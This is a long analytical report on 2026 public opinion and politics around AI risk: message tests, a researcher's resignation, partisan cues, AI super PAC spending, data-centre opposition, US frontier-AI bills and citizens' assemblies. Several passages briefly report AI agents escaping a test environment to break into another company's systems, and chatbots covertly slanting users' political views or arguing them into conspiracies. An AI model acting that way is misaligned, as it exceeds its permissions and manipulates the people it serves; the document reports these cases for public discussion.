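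A warning can change people's beliefs without leading them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages, so everyone saw each message about three times.

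Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last, and it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They advise campaigners to mobilise people around everyday worries, to raise AI's political importance and create demand for laws against the larger risks too.

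The test measures which messages people prefer, not whether any of them changed an opinion. Some theme has to rank last even if every message works. People are also not very good at predicting what would make them act, and in focus groups many who cared deeply about jobs saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter. Following the advice could also lead to laws that are too narrow, since a campaign about teenagers and chatbots may well produce a law that covers only those and does nothing about a model that helps someone make a virus.

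*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, suggests that the messenger also matters. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about a script as they listen. Engagious ran two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women. The script used in late July argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

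In August the firm replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. According to Engagious, the story had "a sizable persuasive effect", and risks that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible. Listeners mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* but didn't ridicule the idea.

The comparison is suggestive but weak. People were not randomly assigned to the two scripts, the groups met on different dates, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not think applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. A proper experiment would give the executives' warnings to half of a large sample and the Hugging Face story to the other half.

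Engagious also found that participants supported six specific measures, including government tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked the specific measures better than "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce them. If this holds for the wider public, campaigners can win support for testing without convincing people that AI might cause extinction. They probably do need to convince people of that risk to win support for a ban on superintelligence, because people would have to give up much more.

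Long arguments may move people further than headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered surveys before and after a public talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from unrestrained AI rose from 50% to 70%. But they had chosen to attend, and their initial estimate was already ten times that of the typical researcher in the 2022 survey. Those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most.

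### The Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation

An incident can alarm people in the AI industry and in legislatures without most voters hearing of it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), American state lawmakers called this and similar incidents "a warning shot to us all". But most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of the break-in until the firm told them.

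Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, resigned in early September with a post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". By 10 September the post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Leike had been much more senior than Coxon.

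Coxon's argument was not new, so something else must explain the difference. Current Anthropic staff publicly backed Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads work there on making AI do what people intend, and he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Lichtenberg also notes that Americans had turned against data centres in February and March, which made them more receptive to the warning.

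Luck may have played a part too. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for the process in which people find a belief more plausible each time they hear it, and so repeat it more. A cascade can spread a false warning as well as a true one, so 150 million views are no evidence that Coxon is right.

There is surprisingly little evidence of a change in public opinion that matches all this attention. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) provides a baseline from before either event. Of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. Repeating those two questions would be the obvious way to look for an effect.

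In a rougher comparison, almost the same share of Americans said AI was moving too fast in a Pew poll in February as in an AP-NORC poll in late September, after the break-in, the resignation and Amodei's appeal. The share who told Quinnipiac they expect AI to do more harm than good also barely changed over those months.

The events may have mostly affected people who were already worried. They may also have made AI matter more to voters, which survey questions about AI's speed wouldn't measure. Politicians reacted within about two days of Coxon's post. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a British Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

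Even if a poll had shown a jump, its cause would have been hard to identify. With two samples of 1,000 people, chance can easily produce a difference of four points. Several events also came close together. In June, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI worldwide. The break-in and *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July, and Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, a few days before Coxon resigned. Coxon's resignation can't have caused the bill, although someone who read about both in the same week might assume it did. Likewise, *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but Anthropic had already been asking for much the same thing.

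Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of news better when it breaks in the middle of a survey. If a pollster interviews people over ten days and an AI researcher resigns on the fifth, the people interviewed before the resignation can serve as a control group for those interviewed after it. This works only if people who answer late resemble those who answer early, which the pollster can partly check by comparing their ages, parties and education. Interviewing the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

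### Panic, self-promotion and fatigue

Some critics think the warnings have started a moral panic, a public fear out of proportion to the danger. President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Semafor reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom". In 2023 the editors of *Nature* called stories about existential risk fearmongering and wanted serious discussion of actual risks instead.

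*Big bang, low bar* answers the *Nature* editorial with a principle from risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that standard, a 5% estimate from the typical researcher is easily enough to justify a public debate. But the principle can't settle how much fear is proportionate, and it could justify alarm about almost any imaginable disaster, so people who issue warnings still have to explain how the disaster would happen. The July break-in supported one step of that explanation by showing that AI agents can get out of a test environment and into another company's computers, though it did not show that they could overpower humanity.

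Critics aim the charge of self-promotion mainly at the companies. A warning that a product might take over the world also advertises how powerful it is, and rules that only large firms can afford would protect them from competition. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's proposals would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". The AI Daily Brief found merit in similar criticisms of *Pacing the Frontier*, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. When Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion.

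This criticism doesn't fit Coxon well. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon explained that the resignation came two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested. Coxon still owns part of OpenAI, but a post accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise its value. The companies' motives are harder to separate, because an executive can sincerely fear a technology and also benefit from saying so. People who play down the danger have interests too. Zuckerberg's company also sells AI and loses if regulators slow it down. Since everyone has an interest, outside evaluators with real access would be more useful than another statement from either side.

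The last complaint is that people get tired of being frightened. Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, described Coxon's post as another doomsday warning that leaves the public anxious and unsure what to do. Jain's poll fits this complaint, since a quarter of voters thought extinction likely and still didn't rank AI among their top issues. Trippenbach and colleagues add that few people have ever searched for "AI extinction", despite years of headlines. They found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides.

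But fatigue can't explain why the most widely read warning came after so many others. People who rank inflation above extinction may feel that they can do something about inflation by voting for a different party. If so, the remedy is to attach a specific request to each warning. *Pacing the Frontier* did this, but its request was to a government and gave ordinary readers nothing to do.

### When an AI system does the persuading

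AI can now be used to sway public opinion on its own regulation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Any group with a modest budget can therefore use AI to argue its case to every voter and answer each voter's particular doubts. Campaigners for a ban could do this, as could an AI company that opposes it.

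The company would have an extra advantage because people already use its chatbot for other things, so it could slant the chatbot's answers about AI laws without telling anyone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of hidden influence in an experiment with 3,160 people, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Opinion moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

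This is fairly reassuring about secret bias and suggests that open persuasion deserves more attention from regulators. Open persuasion is visible, so opponents can reply to it and a law can require campaigners to disclose it. But a small effect on a large number of users could still matter in a close contest. Austrians rejected the Zwentendorf plant by less than one percentage point, although a one-point shift on an opinion scale is not the same as a one-point shift in a vote.

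Persuasion may also work differently on opinions about AI than on opinions about economic policy. Many people have thought little about superintelligence and have no party position to follow, which could make them easier to persuade. Someone who distrusts AI may reject whatever a chatbot says in AI's defence, or may be especially impressed if it argues for a ban on systems like itself.

A chatbot can change people's minds without being right. As the title of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) indicates, language models can also argue people into false beliefs. If opinion on a ban shifted by 20 points after millions of conversations with chatbots, a legislature would have good reason to ask what they had told people before treating the result as consent.

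## Parties, campaign money and government language in the United States

Politicians can change people's minds about AI without offering any argument. They can do so with party cues, which are signals from a party or its leaders about which position supporters should take. Supporters can then take that position without studying the issue themselves. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025) summarises research by Gilens and Murakawa suggesting that cues work better when an issue is complex or when people know little about it. Advanced AI is complex, and people know little about it.

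### How climate change split the parties

During his 1988 presidential campaign, the Republican George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect. As late as 1997, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans.

In the autumn of 1997, Bill Clinton's White House campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, while many Republicans and industry groups campaigned against it. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after this debate. Overall opinion had hardly changed, but Democratic and Republican respondents had moved apart, a shift that the national totals alone would not have shown.

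Voters then reacted to the other party as well as their own. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage and found that Republicans became more sceptical of climate science in response to what Democratic politicians said. Hearing Al Gore defend the science could make a Republican voter doubt it, even if no Republican politician had denied it.

Finally, politicians adjusted to their voters. In 2008, John McCain still ran for president on a plan to cap emissions. Two years later, the Republican congressman Bob Inglis, who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his South Carolina primary. Inglis had also voted to rescue the banks, so climate policy was only part of the reason he lost, but other Republicans had little incentive to take the same risk.

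Cues don't explain the whole split. Limits on emissions would have cost the most in states that produce coal and oil, and many of those states already voted Republican.

### Whether the same is happening to AI

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted replied, but the debates also showed the parties cooperating readily in those early years. The researchers think such cooperation has since become harder, and they name four things that can make a new issue partisan. All four were present in 2026:

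- **The definition of the problem.** Trump describes AI as a race with China, while Sanders describes a handful of billionaires deciding humanity's future.
- **The remedy.** Few people object to a safety test, but a new federal department that can ban systems revives an old argument about big government.
- **The people involved.** Academics can speak to both parties more easily than donors who usually support one of them.
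- **The area of policy.** AI becomes more partisan when legislators treat it as part of a subject on which the parties already disagree, such as policing or the environment.

Polls show gaps of very different sizes. The table includes two waves of a survey from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and most respondents took part in both.

| View | Source and date (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
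|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC in Fortune, September | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| The same | June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Opposed to new data centres nearby | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 57% | 39% | 18 |
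| The same | June–July | 69% | 54% | 15 |

The first two rows give the best reason to suspect a party cue. The gap on speed was about 20 points wider in late September than in early June, and between those polls Sanders announced a ban and Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy. But two pollsters asked the question in different ways, which may explain some of the difference. YouGov would have to repeat its own question to settle this. The gap on regulation, where the wording stayed the same, did not widen, but the second wave ended in July, before the September arguments.

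Democrats' and Republicans' opinions of the industry had been diverging for longer. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the two parties rated AI companies about equally in 2024, but that by 2026 Democrats viewed them less favorably and Republicans more favorably. Axios (2026) suggested that Trump's support for AI may be reassuring some Republicans. Trust in regulators probably also depends on who runs the government. In a 2025 Pew survey, the parties were about equally concerned about AI, but 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats trusted the government to regulate it effectively (Tech Brew, 2025).

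Most voters don't think either party is better on AI. In an NBC News poll from March 2026 (reproduced in The Greek Courier, 2026), 20% said Republicans were better on the issue, 19% said Democrats, 33% said neither was good and 24% said they were about the same. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic lead. In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party had an advantage, although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

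This lack of a party line has probably helped people agree, but it also gives both parties a reason to compete for the issue. Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that by late October Democrats were making anxiety about AI a rallying cry for the 2028 presidential race. If limits on AI become a Democratic cause, Republicans may turn against them, as they did on climate change.

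For now, Republican voters hear conflicting cues. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which puts him on the same side as Sanders. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposes Trump's efforts to override state AI laws. Politico's *Poll* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI plan, as saying that Republican voters mostly don't accept that having no regulation is best.

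The alliance between Sanders and Bannon may not last once a law is being drafted, since a populist who distrusts federal agencies is unlikely to welcome a Department of Artificial Intelligence. They may also disagree about treaties. In a Fox News poll from May, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act on its own. Still, the alliance helps people who want limits, because a Republican who has heard Bannon call for a ban has less reason to see a ban as a Democratic idea.

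### Putting a leader's name on an AI policy

The best way to measure the effect of a party cue is to describe the same policy to two random groups and tell only one of them which politicians support it. No published experiment seems to have done this for a limit on frontier AI. The closest is a poll from a progressive campaign group, Demand Progress' *Preemption polling toplines* (2025), which found that 57% of Democrats opposed a bill to stop states from regulating AI. When a later question described the bill as coming mainly from Trump and some Republicans, about 70% of Democrats wanted their leaders in Congress to oppose it. Trump's name may explain the increase, but the second question also asked what party leaders should do, not what respondents thought of the bill.

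The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but nearly three times the partisan gap on whether the government had regulated AI too little. When a question names two party leaders, many people probably answer based on what they think of the leaders.

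Experiments on subjects other than AI show how strongly the positions of parties and politicians can affect public support for a policy. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied which party supported an imaginary trade agreement, and support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. In a Politico experiment described in Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*, the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill Trump endorsed, while Trump's opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist one. If people respond the same way to AI policy, Trump's endorsement of a limit on AI could win over Republicans and put off some Democrats who already wanted the limit.

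### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came through two networks, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

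Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

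The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42% of it for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI, came second in a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million in support, according to Stan, whose figures are slightly higher than Sledge's.

The side that wanted regulation spent nearly twice as much as the industry's side, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat was not a clear victory for the industry over regulation. The advertising against Bores largely attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software helps the government find and deport immigrants. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose strategy Leading the Future copied, also ran advertisements in 2024 that hardly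 mentioned cryptocurrency. A committee that wants to defeat a candidate will choose whatever subject voters in that district care about most, so the result shows little about what those voters think of the committee's own cause.

The funders of such advertising are also hard to identify. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

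After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The largest amount in those races was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

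Committees can still report impressive win rates if they spend on safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. They won 91% of races overall, but only 56% of the competitive ones, where the money could have made a difference.

The losses are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Democrats did well across the country in November, and Republicans with no connection to AI could have lost the same seats. Legislators may still hesitate to write AI bills because of what happened to Bores, or see an advantage in opposing the industry because of what happened to Andrews. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

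### Data centres as a local grievance

In March 2025 most Americans had heard little about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that 65% of voters that month supported building them across the country and 14% opposed it. By April 2026 about 36% supported it and 53% opposed it, and 65% opposed building them in their own area.

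According to several trackers, opposition to local data centres became the majority view in February and March 2026, although Change Research had already found 52% against local construction in December 2025. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reported a rise from 49% in early spring to 61% in early summer. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. These communities were not typical, since they had been concerned enough to hold a vote, but the measures tested opinion on AI's infrastructure more directly than any race for Congress.

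Some of the opposition is about AI itself. In August the polling firm Public First, which is separate from the campaign network, asked 2,007 adults about data centres with different purposes. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that 42% supported and 24% opposed building more of them for online banking, video and photo storage, while 31% supported and 33% opposed building more for training AI models. Net support was 26 points lower for AI training than for these other services among people planning to vote Democratic, and 13 points lower, though still positive, among those planning to vote Republican.

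Other evidence suggests that people object to the data centres themselves. Change Research asked half its sample about data centres that power technologies such as AI and the other half about facilities that store and process data. National support was 35% with the AI wording and 37% with the other. Perhaps people already assume that a new data centre is for AI, so mentioning AI adds nothing, whereas mentioning banking gives them a different purpose to think about.

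But in the Annenberg surveys, opposition rose by 12 points while opinions of AI's effect on the country stayed the same. Heavy AI users were much less pessimistic about AI than people who never used it, yet about 60% of each group opposed a local data centre. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reports that 18% named water as their main concern, 18% named energy and only 14% named a negative view of AI.

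Many people also resent having no say. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that 77% of respondents were concerned that officials and developers negotiate data centre deals without public input. Data centres are probably also an outlet for wider worries about AI, because residents can attend a hearing on rezoning a field but not one on whether OpenAI should train its next model.

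On 25 March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to address both local and wider concerns with a bill to pause AI data center construction. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) says that construction could resume once national safeguards ensured that AI was safe and effective, that workers shared in its gains, and that it did not raise electricity prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. By then, more than 100 communities had passed their own moratoriums.

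A coalition based on electricity bills is fragile, though. That same month Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others promised the White House that they would build their own power supply so that households would not pay for it. If they keep that promise, neighbours worried about prices may be satisfied, but the models will be no safer. Local bans can also move a data centre to another county without reducing AI development. For people who fear advanced AI, the main value of these bans may be political. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both welcomed the industry, but Lichtenberg reports that they moved to pause or restrict it over the summer.

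### The race with China and the White House Accord

The Trump administration's main argument against slowing down is that China would take the lead. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in September, the week President Xi Jinping visited Washington, according to Roll Call. Trump also told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. If advanced AI will decide which country is strongest and China would not stop, an American pause would give up the lead without removing the danger.

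Many Americans find this persuasive. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. However, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if it meant falling behind China, and that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it.

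The administration does accept some supervision of AI companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December Reuters (2026) reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

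The Accord has the advantage of starting within weeks, while a law might take years. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and breaking a voluntary commitment is not illegal. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but federal law specifies what those auditors must check, and a public board inspects their work.

The Accord may matter most as a cue to Republicans. Trump has endorsed outside audits, so a Republican who wants to make them compulsory can present the requirement as finishing the president's work.

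### What "Super Intelligence" now means

On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed an executive order directing federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". He had complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The order leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

Researchers and campaigners use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks. The government's new term, "Super Intelligence", also covers a program that sorts mail. The renaming could change how people understand Sanders and Casar's bill, though not what it would prohibit, because the bill contains its own definition. Someone who has heard officials call an agency's chatbot Super Intelligence may think that a "superintelligence ban" would take it away, and an opponent could encourage this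 misunderstanding without saying anything false by the government's definition.

Labels can also affect one party more than the other. In an experiment published in 2011, the psychologist Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues asked Americans whether the planet's temperature had been rising, calling this either "global warming" or "climate change". Among Republicans, 44% believed in "global warming" and 60% in "climate change". About 87% of Democrats believed in it under either name.

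The new name might instead backfire on the administration, since people who hear that superintelligence already exists may want limits sooner. Nobody seems to have tested either effect. A pollster could ask half a sample about banning "superintelligence" and the other half about banning "AI that far exceeds human experts at nearly everything", then compare the answers by party. Until someone does, polls that use the word without defining it will be hard to compare with those from before the order.

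### Three attempts to write a law

*The strongest AI bills yet*, by Hashim and colleagues, compares the three major proposals to regulate frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Leading the Future most wants Congress to override stronger state laws, but none of the proposals would do so.

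| Proposal | Sponsor | What distinguishes it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | The lightest of the three | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | A dangerous model could do harm inside the company before release |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start only after 18 months |

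The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what worried voters say they want, because it covers development as well as release and could limit how fast AI is developed. The delay before it takes effect is a serious weakness. If Congress passed it early in 2027, most of it would not take effect until the second half of 2028, and some forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers before then.

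None of the three bills is law, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January. Even after the Democrats' victory in the midterms, a bill will need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. The SAFE AI Act's single Republican backer may therefore matter more to its chances than another dozen Democrats would.

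## Citizens' assemblies on AI

Members of Congress learn what voters think about AI mostly from polls, whose respondents answer within seconds and usually hear no evidence. In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery to mirror the population spends several days hearing evidence and discussing it before making recommendations. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to ancient Athens and dates its revival to the 2010s.

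Denmark was asking ordinary people to judge new technologies well before that revival. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and farming. The board took the name from American conferences where doctors agreed on treatments, but it put lay people in charge. About 15 of them spent two weekends studying the subject and writing questions for experts. They then questioned the experts in public and withdrew to write a report that all of them could accept. Parliament later excluded genetically modified animals from a national research programme. The board recruited its early panels through newspaper advertisements, which attract people who already care about the subject. Choosing members by lottery is meant to prevent that.

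### From 7,000 letters to 40 seats

A lottery only partly prevents self-selection, because people can refuse to take part. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, ran with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Everyone on the list was sent a short questionnaire, which asked about AI and whether they would give up two weekends for the assembly.

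| Stage | People | With a university-level education | On the political right (8–10 on a scale from 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 7,000 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Answered the questionnaire | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Willing and available for four days | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

About one in 40 of the people invited, 177 in all, were willing to come. They were better educated and less right-wing than those who only answered the questionnaire, and those respondents may have differed from the 90% who did not reply. The organisers therefore held a weighted draw, which gave volunteers from under-represented groups a better chance of being chosen. This reduced the share of graduates but could do little about the political imbalance; only three of the people chosen (8.1%) were on the right.

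A weighted draw balances only the characteristics that the organisers choose. Suppose they invite 10,000 people, 3,000 of whom are very worried about AI, and 6% of the worried people accept but only 2% of the others do. That makes 180 worried volunteers and 140 others. A draw for 40 seats could balance age, sex and education perfectly and still seat 22 or 23 worried people, when a representative group would have 12.

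The same could happen with enthusiasts, who may also enjoy spending two weekends on AI. The Swiss organisers balanced participants by age, sex, education and politics, but not by their opinions of AI, although the questionnaire had asked about them. Including those opinions in the draw would have taken almost no extra work.

### Briefing, discussion and voting

On the first day the Swiss members agreed on rules for their discussions and heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center. They then met two members of parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens. Neither came from the right-wing Swiss People's Party, the largest in the country. On the second day the members heard from more experts. Even an accurate introduction can influence the outcome, because members are unlikely to discuss a danger or a remedy that nobody has mentioned.

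Members then worked in small groups. Confident people tend to talk more in such groups, so the facilitators ran an exercise to make everyone aware of this. Discussion can also make the views of like-minded people more extreme. This happened in most groups in a 2005 experiment in Colorado, where about 60 people from a liberal city and a conservative one discussed climate change and other subjects with others from their own city. Assemblies try to avoid this by mixing the groups and giving each a facilitator.

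By the end of the first weekend, the Swiss assembly had eight clusters of issues. On the third day it cut these to five and split into five groups, one for each. On the last day the groups drafted proposals, and the whole assembly debated them, settled some disputes by vote and edited the wording on a large screen. With 40 members in five groups, about eight people drafted each proposal, and the other 32 had part of a day to object. A deadline also encourages vague wording that nobody minds. A secret vote on each proposal, with published totals, would at least show how many members had doubts.

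### How a deliberative poll differs

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. The organisers survey a random sample, send its members briefing materials that experts on opposing sides have checked, and bring them together in person or online. The participants discuss the subject in small moderated groups and question a panel of experts. At the end they privately answer the original survey again. They do not write recommendations or try to reach agreement.

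The result therefore measures how individual opinions changed, which an assembly's report can't do. A good deliberative poll also surveys a control group that does not take part. Suppose support for pausing AI rises from 40% to 55% among participants, while a frightening incident in the news raises it from 40% to 45% in the control group. Taking part then accounts for about 10 of the 15 points, and the news for the other five.

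In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues held a deliberative poll that brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend, with 844 others as a control group. Democrats and Republicans moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most. But unlike members of a citizens' assembly, participants in a deliberative poll can only answer the questions they are given, so they can't propose a ban on superintelligence if nobody has listed one.

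### What people have asked for on AI

| Exercise | Members | Subject | What they wanted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | 11 | The debates around Britain's AI safety summit | An international body for AI, a role for citizens in British rules, help for workers | The government had not commissioned the panel and did not have to reply |
| Meta and Stanford deliberative poll, 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should behave | Majorities accepted chatbots that remember users or seem human, if users know | Meta remained free to decide |
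| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 | AI's place in the EU | A broad vision for AI and an active role for citizens | Belgium held the EU presidency, but the European Parliament had already passed the AI Act |
| Taiwanese online assembly, 2024 | About 450 | False information and scams online | Duties on large platforms to check content and advertisers | A law four months later made platforms verify advertisers |
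| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 | AI in Switzerland | A federal AI office, independent audits, labels for human work, a levy on providers whose AI destroys jobs | The organisers undertook to publicise the proposals |
| European Citizens' Panel, 2026 | About 150 | Democratic resilience | 23 recommendations, with AI as one subject among several | The European Commission received them on 22 November |

People in all six exercises mainly asked for oversight, openness or a larger role for citizens. None of the six produced a call to stop building more capable AI. The Swiss members came closest to a red line, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". They did not want AI to make decisions for them and called for limits on how much AI systems can decide by themselves. But they put this in their preamble and did not specify in their 20 proposals which decisions should be off limits. In the survey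 beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

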